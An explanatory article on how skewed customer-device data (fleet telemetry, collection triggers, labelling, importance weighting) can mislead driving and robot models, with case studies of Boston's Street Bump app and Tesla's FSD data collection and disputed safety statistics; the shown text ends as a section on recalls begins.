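# How skewed data from customers' cars, appliances and robots leads to failures in physical AI

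## How device data becomes training data, and how it can mislead

Physical AI is the industry's term for machine-learning systems that move something in the real world, such as a car, a robot vacuum or a household robot that folds laundry. The learned model that controls the machine is called an embodied model. It needs many training examples, and a company that has already sold devices can collect them cheaply. The devices send back fleet telemetry (video, sensor readings and records of what the controls did), the company trains a new model on some of it, and the devices receive the new model as a software update.

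*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts the upper end of the data supply at hundreds of millions of hours of clips, more than anyone can efficiently train on. Even a sample that large can be skewed, because customers decide whether to buy the device, where to take it and when to switch it on. The next customer may live somewhere quite different. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. One common source is selection bias, a skew that arises because some owners, places or moments are more likely than others to enter the data.

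It is much harder to show that skewed data caused a car or robot to fail than to see how it could, because these machines also fail for reasons unrelated to data.

### One moment, from the street to the model

In a hypothetical case, a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van on a wet November evening, and the driver of an oncoming car brakes hard. The car's cameras record all of it. The two seconds of footage must pass through eight steps before they can influence a driving model, and each step is more likely to let through some kinds of moments than others.

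The data depends first on who buys the device. Cars with cameras and a data connection are usually fairly new, so streets where people drive old cars contribute little, and Tesla's recordings come from the roads that Tesla owners drive. Owners also have to consent to sharing data, and it is hard to find out how those who refuse differ from those who agree, because they send nothing. Some recording may also happen only while a driver-assistance feature is on. People presumably turn such a feature on where they trust it and off where it makes them nervous, so fewer recordings come from the places that make them nervous.

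The next step is the collection trigger, a rule on the device that decides which moments to record and upload. A car's cameras produce far more video than its maker wants to pay to transfer. A trigger might fire when the driver brakes hard, when the driver takes over from the system, when the driver's action differs from the model's plan, or when the cameras detect an object the engineers have asked for. The two seconds of data showing the cyclist are kept because the driver braked. If the driver hadn't noticed and the cyclist had swerved clear, a braking trigger would have kept nothing. Triggers can also overrepresent some events, since a rule that selects near misses will make them more common in the training set than on the road.

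The car then has to upload the clip to the company. If the car is usually parked overnight in a basement garage without a connection, newer recordings may overwrite the clip first. After the upload, people or software label what the clip contains, which can introduce a different sort of error. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguishes training data that reproduce biased human decisions from training data that come from a biased sample. As an example of biased decisions, it describes a British medical school in the 1980s whose admissions software reproduced the prejudices of earlier selectors. In imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what people did in recorded situations, the driver's own action serves as the label. If most drivers pass cyclists too closely, a model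 trained on even a perfectly representative sample of drivers will learn to do the same.

At the training step, the company picks a subset of its data. Dimlioglu and colleagues grouped driving clips by type, ran small pilot trainings to estimate how much each group improved the driving score, and kept adding clips from whichever group had the largest estimated gain. Their model matched one trained on all the clips while using 42% fewer. This method can partly make up for a lopsided pool, but it can only choose clips that the pool contains. The last step is release. When a company ships the model to a new country or widens its operating limits (the roads, weather, speeds and places in which it allows the system to run), the mix of situations in use changes immediately, while the training data stay the same.

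None of these steps needs to be badly skewed for the result to be. Suppose that at each of five steps a snowy rural moment is 70% as likely to get through as a dry highway moment. The rates multiply, and $0.7^5$ is about 0.17, so the snowy moment ends up with roughly a sixth of its proper share. And ordinary training takes the shares as it finds them. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard imitation-learning objective as a plain average over the $N$ recorded pairs of a situation and the human's action in it:

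$$\text{training loss}=\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_N}{N}$$

Here $d_1$ measures how far the model's action is from the human's in the first recording, $d_2$ in the second, and so on. Each recording has a weight of $1/N$, so a kind of moment that makes up 1% of the recordings gets 1% of the total weight.

### Street Bump, and a measurement from phones

Boston built a small version of this pipeline in 2011 and 2012. Its app used the phone's motion sensor and GPS to log jolts while the owner drove, according to the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page. The driver had to start the app before each trip. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014) says the city sent an inspection crew once many users had recorded a bump in the same spot. Under that rule, potholes wait longer for inspection where fewer drivers use the app. If one driver in 50 runs it in one district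 and one in 500 in another, the same pothole on an equally busy street takes ten times as long to reach the required count in the second district.

Education Week (2013) reported the researcher Kate Crawford's objection that Street Bump captured data only where smartphones were plentiful, leaving out poorer areas and areas with many elderly residents. In April 2014 John Podesta, then an adviser to President Obama, said in a speech that the app had ended up steering city services to wealthier neighbourhoods (TechCentral.ie, *Big data not without class*). The White House's *Big Data* (2014), published a month later, contradicts him. It says the team spotted the risk before launch and gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who serve all parts of Boston equally, then used the public's recordings as a supplement. This account came from the app's former project manager, who is not a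 neutral witness, but it is specific and Podesta's office was well placed to check it. Street Bump is therefore a good example of how skewed data could misdirect city services, but it seems not to have done so in practice.

Boston dealt with the skewed data by deliberately sending recorders everywhere, rather than by correcting the data arithmetically. The phone data also revealed a skew in the older source of information, residents' complaints, which were mostly about potholes even though the app found sunken manhole covers four times as often. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Residents algorithms see different problems* describes a similar pairing, in which systematic road scans are used to check uneven reports from residents.

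Phone data show how unevenly users can contribute. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) measures how many location points came from each of about 2 million people in the ten largest US cities in April 2019, all of whom had opted in. In New York, 20% of the users supplied about 60% of the points, which gives a Gini index of 0.54 (0 means that everyone contributes equally, 1 that a single person contributes everything). The paper compares this with income inequality, although its abstract calls it wealth inequality. New York's index for income is almost the same, at 0.55, but in most of the ten cities the phone data are more unequal than income. In Philadelphia, for example, the index is 0.60 for phone data and 0.53 for income.

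The heavy contributors also went to different places. In New York, the tenth of users who produced the most data made far fewer trips in Manhattan, and considerably more on Staten Island, than the tenth who produced the least. A traffic model built from the raw points would therefore give Staten Island too much weight.

The study suggests that a company would struggle to correct the skew using census data, because the link between demographics and data volume varies by city. Poorer neighbourhoods had fewer data points in every city studied, by up to 14.5% in Phoenix but only 4.9% in San Jose. Neighbourhoods with a high share of graduates had up to 24.6% more points in San Antonio but up to 7% fewer in New York, so a correction tuned in one city can adjust the data in the wrong direction in another. The researchers doubt that a universal correction is feasible. They also reject post-stratification,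 which counts under-represented groups more heavily, because someone with thirty points a month still has a patchy record after reweighting. Data cleaning makes the skew worse, since analysts commonly drop people with few points, and the researchers themselves dropped anyone below about one a day. These figures are neighbourhood averages for phones, and a car fleet with its own triggers will have its own pattern, but voluntary data from cars is probably uneven too.

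### When a skew matters, and when arithmetic can repair it

A lopsided sample does not always produce a bad model. Much depends on what exactly differs between training and use.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of responses, given the input, stays fixed. For example, Seattle has more wet roads than Phoenix, but a wet road calls for a longer following distance in both cities.

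The correct action can differ between places even when the camera image is identical. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they may not unless a sign allows it. Adding more recordings from Ohio therefore reinforces the model's error in Manhattan. Giving the model its location as an input helps, because it can then learn New York's rule separately if the training data contain enough examples from there.

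The training data may contain no examples of a situation. Coverage means whether they contain any. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, separating a changed mix of familiar groups from environments that never appeared in training.

Write $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the share of situation $x$ in use, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ for its share in the training data, and $\text{error}(x)$ for how often the model gets it wrong. The expected error in use is

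$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\text{error}(x)$$

A company that tests its model on recordings from the same skewed fleet measures the sum with $p_{\text{train}}$ in place of $p_{\text{use}}$. Importance weighting repairs this by counting each recording more or less, with the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Multiply $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ by $w(x)$ and the training share cancels, leaving $p_{\text{use}}(x)$.

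Suppose a fleet has 10,000 test clips, 95% of them in clear weather and 5% in rain. The model fails on 1% of the clear clips and 10% of the rainy ones. In real use, 30% of driving happens in rain.

| Situation | Test clips | Failures | Share in use | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 95 | 70% | 0.74 | 70 |
| Rain | 500 | 50 | 30% | 6 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 145 | 100% | | 370 |

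The raw error is 1.45%, but the weighted error, which is what customers will encounter, is 3.7%. The correction makes the estimate less precise because 500 rainy clips now carry 30% of the weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about 4,300, so the 10,000 weighted clips give roughly as much precision as 4,300 clips from actual use. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best amount of correction depends on the severity of the shift, how extreme the weights are, how accurately they can be estimated, how noisy the data are and how well the model fits. Jiao and colleagues add that weighting can be unhelpful. If parked cars in the new market are mostly white, weighting for their colour makes the estimate noisier and teaches the model nothing about driving.

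Suppose the company starts selling the car somewhere with snow. Use becomes 65% clear, 25% rain and 10% snow, but the fleet has never recorded snow, so the weight for snow is $0.10/0$, which is undefined. The two known situations contribute $0.65\times0.01+0.25\times0.10=3.15\%$. If the model fails on 2% of snowy moments, the true error is 3.35%. If it fails on 60%, the true error is 9.15%. The recordings contain no evidence for either figure, and an analyst who rescales the remaining weights to add up to one gets a reassuring 3.5%. A single snowy clip among the 10,000 would make the sum computable again, with a weight of 1,000, but the whole estimate for snow would depend on that clip.

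No two camera frames are identical, so training data cover a situation when they contain something similar enough. Those data can also come from outside the fleet. Sathyam and Li, two engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, argue in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) that pre-training on very broad image and text data helps a model cope with scenes that its driving data lack. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes real driving data as skewed toward frequent, safe scenes and adds synthetic ones. Some gaps come from the model itself, since its small mistakes can carry it into positions that no human demonstrator ever entered. Researchers call this compounding error.

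### Why weights can fade during training

So far, the weights have only been used to correct a measurement. A company would also like to use them in training, so that errors in rain count for more. The results of doing this with large neural networks have been disappointing.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but it mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data. They compared 17 differently weighted versions, taking each version's answer as a vote over nine runs. On an average test image, 82% of the versions agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. A language model that judged whether two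 sentences were paraphrases behaved much the same way. Removing examples of one class did change the network's predictions.

Weights on training examples determine where a small model makes its mistakes, because it cannot fit every example. A large network can fit them all, so there is no trade-off for the weights to influence. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest version of the argument. Giving a point a weight of three has the same effect as including it in the data three times, and repeating a point does not move the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

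Wang and colleagues blamed the loss function, the formula that scores mistakes in training, rather than weighting itself. Under the usual loss functions, the penalty on an example shrinks exponentially as the network grows more confident about it, and the weights lose their effect. With a penalty that shrinks more slowly, weighting worked again and beat the weighted standard loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Zhai and colleagues were more pessimistic, proving that for very wide networks a family of weighting schemes, including ones that keep adjusting the weights during training, ends up close to the result of unweighted training. Penalising large parameters, a common remedy, helps only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They too left open the possibility that a different loss function would help.

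These experiments were mostly about classifying images, and results seem better for robots. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) used a small model to learn how often to sample from each source of robot demonstrations, then trained much larger models on that mix. Average success rose from 68.4% to 76.2%, and success on the worst source rose from 51.4% to 68.5%. The method samples more from sources where the small model does worse than a reference model, and so has room to improve. When the researchers dropped the reference model and favoured sources with high error, the method sampled more from noisy demonstrations that no model could have fitted, and success on the worst source fell by 14.3 points.

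This probably does not contradict Byrd and Lipton. Human demonstrations are noisy, and a robot model with a fixed training budget need not fit every one of them, so weights can still influence which ones it fits best. For driving, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. So weighting and resampling are worth trying when a situation is rare in the data, but if it is missing entirely, developers have to record or simulate it.

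### Four explanations for one failure

If the car from the snow example hits a snowbank, skewed data may be the cause, but there are other plausible explanations. The sensors may not have detected the snowbank. A rule that an engineer wrote without using data may have determined what the car did. Or a person may have used the car in a way its maker had ruled out.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
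|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | The situation is rare or absent in the training data; error rises as examples get scarcer; adding examples cures the fault with sensors and rules unchanged | The training data hold plenty of such examples, and the model still fails |
| Sensor limits | A person looking at the raw recording cannot find the obstacle either; failures follow glare, dirt or distance; the cure is new hardware | The obstacle is plain in the recording |
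| A programmed rule | Logs show a correct detection and then a wrong action; the cure is a changed threshold or condition | The faulty output came from the learned model |
| Human misuse | Logs show use outside the operating limits, or ignored warnings to pay attention | The person was attentive and within the limits, and had no time to react |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. Misuse tends to explain why an error hurt someone, and much less often why the machine made the error. In a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while a human must supervise throughout, an inattentive driver and a badly trained model can both be at fault at the same time. If a software update fixes the problem, that rules out a hard limit of the sensors but little else, because an update can contain a retrained model, a new rule or both.

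A single crash in an unusual situation does not prove much about the training data, since a model with perfectly matched data would still fail sometimes. The failure rate is better evidence, but it can still be ambiguous. Snow, for example, is both scarce in many fleets' data and hard on cameras, so either problem could explain a high failure rate. Situations that involve only one of these problems are more informative. An unusual vehicle in bright sunshine is rare but easy to see, while a familiar car against a low sun is common but hard to see. Failures that cluster around the unusual vehicle suggest a problem with the data, while failures that cluster around the low sun suggest a problem with the cameras.

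## Tesla's customer fleet and the miles it records

Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from customers' cars, along with some from cars driven by its staff. Its main driving product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a paid feature that steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on highways and city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD switched on, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators. The dashboard describes the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates safe human driving.

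Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive on each kind of road, but not how many of its training clips come from each. The road figures below therefore measure customers' driving, and outsiders can only guess at the mix of roads in the training set.

### How a car decides what to send

At Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019, Elon Musk told investors that the network could predict the path of a road around a corner that its cameras could not see past. It had learned this from how people drive such roads. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) took Musk to mean that the cars supply this kind of training data whether or not Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance feature, is on. The training labels take almost no extra work to produce, because the car records the path the road actually took when the driver rounds the bend a few seconds later.

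A second method compares a new model's predictions with what happens on the road. The model runs in "shadow mode", making predictions as the car drives but without controlling it. According to a 2021 description by NVIDIA, the car logs the model's mistakes, and engineers use them to build a training set of difficult scenes. Comparing the model with the driver reveals only disagreements, so it misses mistakes that both would make, such as rolling through the same stop sign.

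In a conference talk that year, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the fleet was running 221 collection triggers that engineers had written by hand, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. In each of seven rounds, the team ran a model in shadow mode, looked at its predictions, adjusted the triggers, collected and labelled new clips, and retrained the model. This produced a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving. That is less than 0.3% of one day's driving for a million cars that each drive an hour a day. With so little driving selected, the triggers could easily influence the training set more than the roads that owners usually drive on.

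*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent that goes back to a 2018 application, describes how one kind of trigger works. If the driving network has trouble with tunnel exits, engineers collect a small number of examples, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, and run them through the network already in the cars. They train a small classifier to give a high score to the numbers that an intermediate layer of the network computes for tunnel exits. Tesla sends this classifier to the cars over the air, without changing the driving software, and it scores camera images as people drive. When a score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images over Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. Staff discard the false matches, label the rest and train a new model.

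The patent also allows for extra conditions, such as the car's location, the type of road, the time of day or a recent disengagement. A trigger might collect tunnel images only at dawn and dusk. To avoid near-duplicates, it might fire at most once every 30 minutes, and only after the car has been driving for 20 minutes. With that rule, a car used only for fifteen-minute trips would never send anything. A patent lists what a company might want to do, so it is not evidence that Tesla uses this rule.

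Tesla's patent also describes how to collect more data from a particular place. Once enough cars have sent images from one spot, the server can tell other cars nearby to run the same classifier, or to upload images regardless of its score. This helps because a classifier trained on a few hundred examples will miss objects seen from unfamiliar angles. The method has the same drawback as Boston's rule for inspecting potholes, because an unusual junction reaches the threshold sooner where many Teslas pass. The patent says such collection may require the owner to opt in.

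Tesla can collect and label data from its fleet very quickly. When it removed radar from its cars in 2021 and switched to cameras alone, it collected 10,000 clips and labelled them automatically within a week to fix the new system's errors, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). Human labellers would have needed several months. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021) describes the clips as 45 seconds to a minute long, with video, motion and location data, from customers' cars or engineering cars. Tesla's servers run large neural networks over each clip and combine the results into a final set of labels. People still do some of the labelling. A job advertisement from Tesla (2025) sought staff to label data "coming directly from the fleet of vehicles".

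A fleet as large as Tesla's is less likely than a small company's to miss a situation entirely. Tesla's dashboard shows about 27 billion miles driven in North America between January and October 2025, so something a driver meets once in a million miles would have come up around 27,000 times. But these encounters happen only where Teslas drive, and a trigger has to detect them. Tesla simulates scenes that are still hard to source, and it gave the example of people chasing a dog at its 2021 AI Day. In Europe, where few customers could use FSD, trained staff drove about 2 million miles by hand to produce training data.

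### Whose driving the cars record

On its public safety page, Tesla describes a large and varied fleet, with more than three million cars in the United States and some in every state. It says the Model Y was the country's second-bestselling vehicle in 2023 and 2024, excluding pickups. Owners drive over 30 billion miles a year, roughly 1% of all miles Americans drive. Having cars in every state does not tell us much about how the fleet is distributed, because a fleet with a third of its cars in California could also have some in every state.

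Some owners think a Californian skew affects how FSD drives. Jalopnik's *Tesla's FSD Is Biased Towards Influencers And Elon Musk* quotes forum users who say FSD drives better in California than in Colorado. Electrek's Fred Lambert, who had used a test version for more than two years, found that it performed worse in Quebec and the Northeast than in influencers' videos, which came mainly from California. In *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024), he suspected that the training had relied heavily on West Coast roads. Quebec's snow and faded lane markings could also explain the difference, and none of these drivers compared similar roads in similar weather.

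The price of FSD also affects which drivers use it. The feature cost as much as $15,000 in the United States in 2022, and Tesla later offered it for $99 a month. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) suggests that people who pay may be older, more careful and more likely to live in affluent areas with better roads. Philip Koopman is an engineer who has long worked on autonomous vehicle safety, but this point is conjecture because he has no data on who the subscribers are. He also calculates roughly how much the average equipped car uses FSD. Dividing 6.4 billion FSD miles by the 2.9 million US cars that a federal filing lists as equipped gives about 2,200 miles per car over its whole life, whereas Tesla's own figures imply about 10,000 miles of driving per car each year. Many of the equipped cars have never had the feature activated, so the people who do use it must drive well over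 2,200 miles with it on average.

In 2021 Tesla added an explicit test of driving style. Until then, only Tesla staff and a small group of owners had the version of FSD that could handle city streets. That September Tesla let other buyers request it if they let the company monitor their driving. Each driver got a Safety Score from 0 to 100, based on forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely and how often Autopilot shut itself off because the driver had ignored its warnings. The first new users, about a thousand people in October 2021, had perfect scores. Tesla then lowered the required score in stages, and in November 2022 it opened the feature to every buyer in North America who asked.

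Releasing unfinished software this way was reasonable for safety, because careful drivers are more likely to catch its mistakes, but it skewed the data. Hard braking is more common in dense traffic, where other drivers cut in, so someone with an empty suburban commute could get a perfect score more easily than an equally good driver in Manhattan. Early recordings of customers using FSD therefore probably overrepresented careful drivers in easy places. Careful drivers may also take over sooner, ending the clip before it shows what the model would have done. The score requirement did not restrict recordings of ordinary manual driving, and Tesla has not disclosed how much data from 2021 it still trains on.

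A different sort of selection can happen after the upload. In July 2024 Business Insider published interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of whom asked not to be named. According to Electrek's summary, they said Tesla scrutinised clips from Musk's cars meticulously and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers. John Bernal, a former Autopilot analyst and test driver, and three other former workers said managers had told them when a clip came from Musk's car and asked them to handle it with care. According to Jalopnik, Tesla usually rated labellers on speed, but Bernal and two others said they were told to spend longer on Musk's clips, which then went through an extra quality check.

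Better labels on a few thousand clips would barely change the average error that training minimises. How engineers spend their time would matter more. If a YouTuber's car keeps hesitating at one junction and the team writes a trigger to collect thousands of similar scenes, the model improves at that junction and others like it. The employees' accounts of how Tesla handled the clips are consistent and specific enough to be credible. There is much less evidence that the software ended up better on those routes. One former employee thought Musk obviously saw the software at its best, but nobody has published a comparison of error rates on favoured and ordinary routes.

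### Where people switch FSD on

The dashboard provides much better evidence of when customers choose to use the feature. It divides North American driving from January to October 2025 into four classes of road. Highways are limited-access roads such as interstates, and arterials are other major through roads with few driveways and stops. Urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, with buses, parked cars and pedestrians. Local access roads are mostly residential streets and service roads. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, the computer and cameras that Tesla introduced in 2023. The figures for manual driving cover Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

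| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Weight | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.07% | 45.66% | 0.72 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 10.53% | 10.05% | 0.95 | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.10% | 33.05% | 1.50 | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.29% | 11.25% | 2.62 | 0.597 | 0.999 |

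People use FSD disproportionately on highways, where collisions are rarest, and much less on local streets, where they are most common. The weight is the manual share divided by the FSD share, the same importance weight as in the earlier rain example. On the roads where people actually used it, FSD's overall rate of major collisions per million miles was

$$0.6307(0.118)+0.1053(0.144)+0.2210(0.383)+0.0429(0.597)\approx0.200$$

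With the same four collision rates but the manual mix of roads, it would have been

$$0.4566(0.118)+0.1005(0.144)+0.3305(0.383)+0.1125(0.597)\approx0.262$$

Manual driving had a rate of 0.507. FSD's rate was about 61% lower before the correction for road mix and about 48% lower after it, so road mix accounts for roughly a fifth of the original difference. Adjusting manual driving to FSD's mix of roads instead gives a gap of 49%, so the choice of mix makes little difference.

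Reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise, and it does here because only 49 major collisions happened with FSD on local streets, yet they account for a quarter of the total reweighted rate. Allowing for chance in the FSD counts, the corrected rate could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.29, which corresponds to a gap of 43% to 54%.

Tesla's dashboard compares FSD with manual driving separately on each class of road, so its main comparison does not need this correction. FSD's rate of major collisions is 45% lower on highways, 69% lower on arterials, 50% lower on urban collectors and 40% lower on local roads. The reweighting matters when combining all the miles into a single number.

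The mix of roads also changes as the software changes. In the first quarter of 2024, 73% of FSD miles were on highways and 2.3% on local roads. By October 2025 the shares were 62% and 4.7%, while the mix for manual driving had hardly changed. Tesla attributes the shift to version 13 of the software, which it released at the end of 2024. If that is correct, people began using FSD on more difficult streets once it handled them better, and Tesla gained more recordings of FSD there. Where the software drives poorly, people could use it less, leaving Tesla with fewer recordings of it.

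### What road class leaves out

The risk of driving a mile can vary greatly, even on the same street. Tesla acknowledges in the dashboard that it cannot currently control its fleet-wide comparisons for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It adds that these factors could influence when drivers turn FSD on, and that readers should treat the results as observational associations rather than the results of a randomised experiment.

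Koopman calls this the problem of "easy miles". He cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. A human then drives through the glare, and any crash more than a few seconds after FSD switches off counts as a manual-driving crash.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that a quarter of manually driven miles are difficult, for instance at night in heavy rain, and that a difficult mile is five times as dangerous as an easy one. Suppose also that FSD drives only as safely as people do. If nobody used it on difficult miles, its collision rate would still be half that of manual driving. If a tenth of its miles were difficult, its rate would be 30% lower. A moderate preference for easy conditions could therefore explain a good part of the 48%, but to explain all of it, drivers would have to avoid using FSD almost completely in some very dangerous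 conditions.

The drivers and cars also differ, since the manual group includes older Teslas and owners who never bought FSD. One study in the dashboard avoids much of this problem by using a trigger that Tesla sent only to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Between 6 October and 26 November 2025, the trigger logged 877 million lane changes, some made by FSD and some by a person. Minor collisions (impacts too light to set off an airbag) were less frequent per lane change with FSD than with a person driving, by 99% on highways and 95% on other roads.

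Those reductions are suspiciously large. The dashboard shows only 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions per mile with FSD, depending on the road. One possible reason is that people take over for awkward lane changes, such as forcing their way into a queue at an exit, and leave the simple ones to the car. The trigger counts a lane change only if the turn signal is on. This probably makes the human drivers look safer than they are, since it leaves out everyone who swerved without signalling. Limiting the study to FSD owners makes the two groups of drivers more alike, but those owners still decide which lane changes to hand over to the car.

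### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has made bolder claims in its advertising than on its dashboard. In November 2025 it announced that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Tesla had to estimate separate US averages for highways and other roads, because the federal crash data do not divide roads in the same way. It took the relative collision rates on the two kinds of road from its own manually driven fleet and applied them to the national total. It called the fleet "a reasonably representative approximation", citing its size, its presence in every state, the popularity of the Model Y and the miles its owners drive. Tesla makes this claim about how crash rates vary between roads, not about the training set.

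The method carries any skew in Tesla's fleet into the national figure. In the dashboard's data, the collision rate for manual driving on highways is 42% of the rate for all manual driving. If Tesla owners kept the same collision rate on each class of road but drove FSD's mix of roads, their overall rate would be lower, and the highway rate would be 54% of it. The estimate for the average American on a highway would then rise by more than a quarter without any change in how Americans drive.

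Tesla's report uses Teslas from before 2014, which lack modern safety features, as a stand-in for the average American car. Koopman observes that away from highways these old Teslas had a major collision every 776,000 miles, compared with every 505,000 miles in Tesla's estimate for the country. He suggests that their drivers may be better, that they may drive in safer places, or that Tesla may be missing some crashes. Any of these would be a reason to doubt that Tesla's fleet is representative of the country's cars. He also compares Tesla's ratio of off-highway to highway collisions with federal death rates on rural and urban roads. That comparison is less persuasive, because deaths and airbag deployments are different outcomes, and many rural roads are not highways in Tesla's sense.

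The choice of baseline matters more than the road mix. Koopman notes that Tesla reports 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, against 1.5 million for its estimate of the US average, which makes FSD look 5.9 times as safe. The ratio drops to 1.8 if the baseline is recent Teslas driven manually, which go about 5 million miles between major collisions. Koopman does not consider even that comparison sound. The 1.8 ratio happens to match the dashboard's highway comparison, where FSD's rate is 45% lower.

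In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these complaints in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They objected that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a set that includes many milder crashes. They also objected that Tesla compares its new cars with a much older national fleet. Both are strong objections to the claim about the US average, but they don't affect the dashboard's comparison of FSD with recent Teslas under manual control.

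The senators' other two complaints could affect both comparisons. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look very slightly worse. A 30-second window would include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD, so it would be fairest to publish the results for both windows.

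The remaining complaint is that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Missing reports lower Tesla's crash count relative to police records, but they would distort a comparison between FSD and manual driving only if reports went missing more often in one than in the other.

The letter relies on Koopman's article for some of these points and on a Reuters investigation from May 2026 for many of the rest, so it adds more political weight than new evidence. Reuters spoke to former Tesla data labellers who described clips of cars hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid construction zones and nearly striking children. These accounts show that the failures happened but not how often, because labellers see clips selected by triggers, and many triggers are set to detect problems.

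The senators also criticise NHTSA for not requiring companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can turn crash counts into rates, let alone adjust them for road type or weather. The senators asked the agency to require both figures, along with crash severity and operating conditions. Koopman concludes that nothing useful follows from Tesla's November report, and that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. The dashboard's comparison by road class is better evidence than what he was criticising. Given that comparison, FSD probably has some benefit with an attentive driver, though the size of the benefit is uncertain and the comparison cannot show how FSD would perform without that driver.

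### From miles driven to clips in training

The road mix of FSD miles would be a poor guide to the mix of the training data, because a Tesla's cameras also record when a person is driving. In these figures, people drove 13 times as many miles manually as Hardware 4 cars drove with FSD on. The combined miles are 47% highway and 11% local roads, close to the manual mix. If Tesla sampled clips evenly from all of this driving, drivers' preference for using FSD on highways would barely affect the road mix of the training data.

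Tesla does not sample evenly, however, and triggers can greatly change the mix. The dashboard counts automatic emergency braking activations on each class of road, so we can work out what a trigger on those events would collect. Tesla has not said that it uses exactly this trigger.

| Road class | Share of all miles | Share of emergency-braking events |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| Arterial | 10.1% | 9.5% |
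| Urban collector | 32.3% | 40.7% |
| Local access | 10.8% | 20.5% |

This rule alone would nearly double local streets' share of the collected data and cut highways' share by more than a third. It would also collect very little of FSD's driving, which accounts for 7% of the miles but only 1.4% of the emergency-braking events. To find the model's mistakes, Tesla would need other triggers, such as the recent disengagements mentioned in its patent, and those can fire only on roads where people were willing to turn the system on.

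## Recalls and defect investigations of driver assistance in Tesla and Xiaomi cars

Tesla's safety figures show how often its cars crash, but not why. Recall filings and federal defect investigations cover particular failures, and a few contain enough detail to identify the cause. Recall filings and investigations rarely mention training data, because NHTSA can determine that a car is unsafe without knowing how its software learned to drive.

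### How a US defect case works

A carmaker that decides its cars have a safety defect must file a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. The form has fields for the number of cars, the defect, the risk, the cause, the events leading up to the decision and the remedy. A company can leave out the cause, and the form then shows "NR", for "not reported". The form has no field for training data or miles driven, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the filing alone. A recall for a software fault is usually an over-the-air update, so owners don't have to take the car anywhere.

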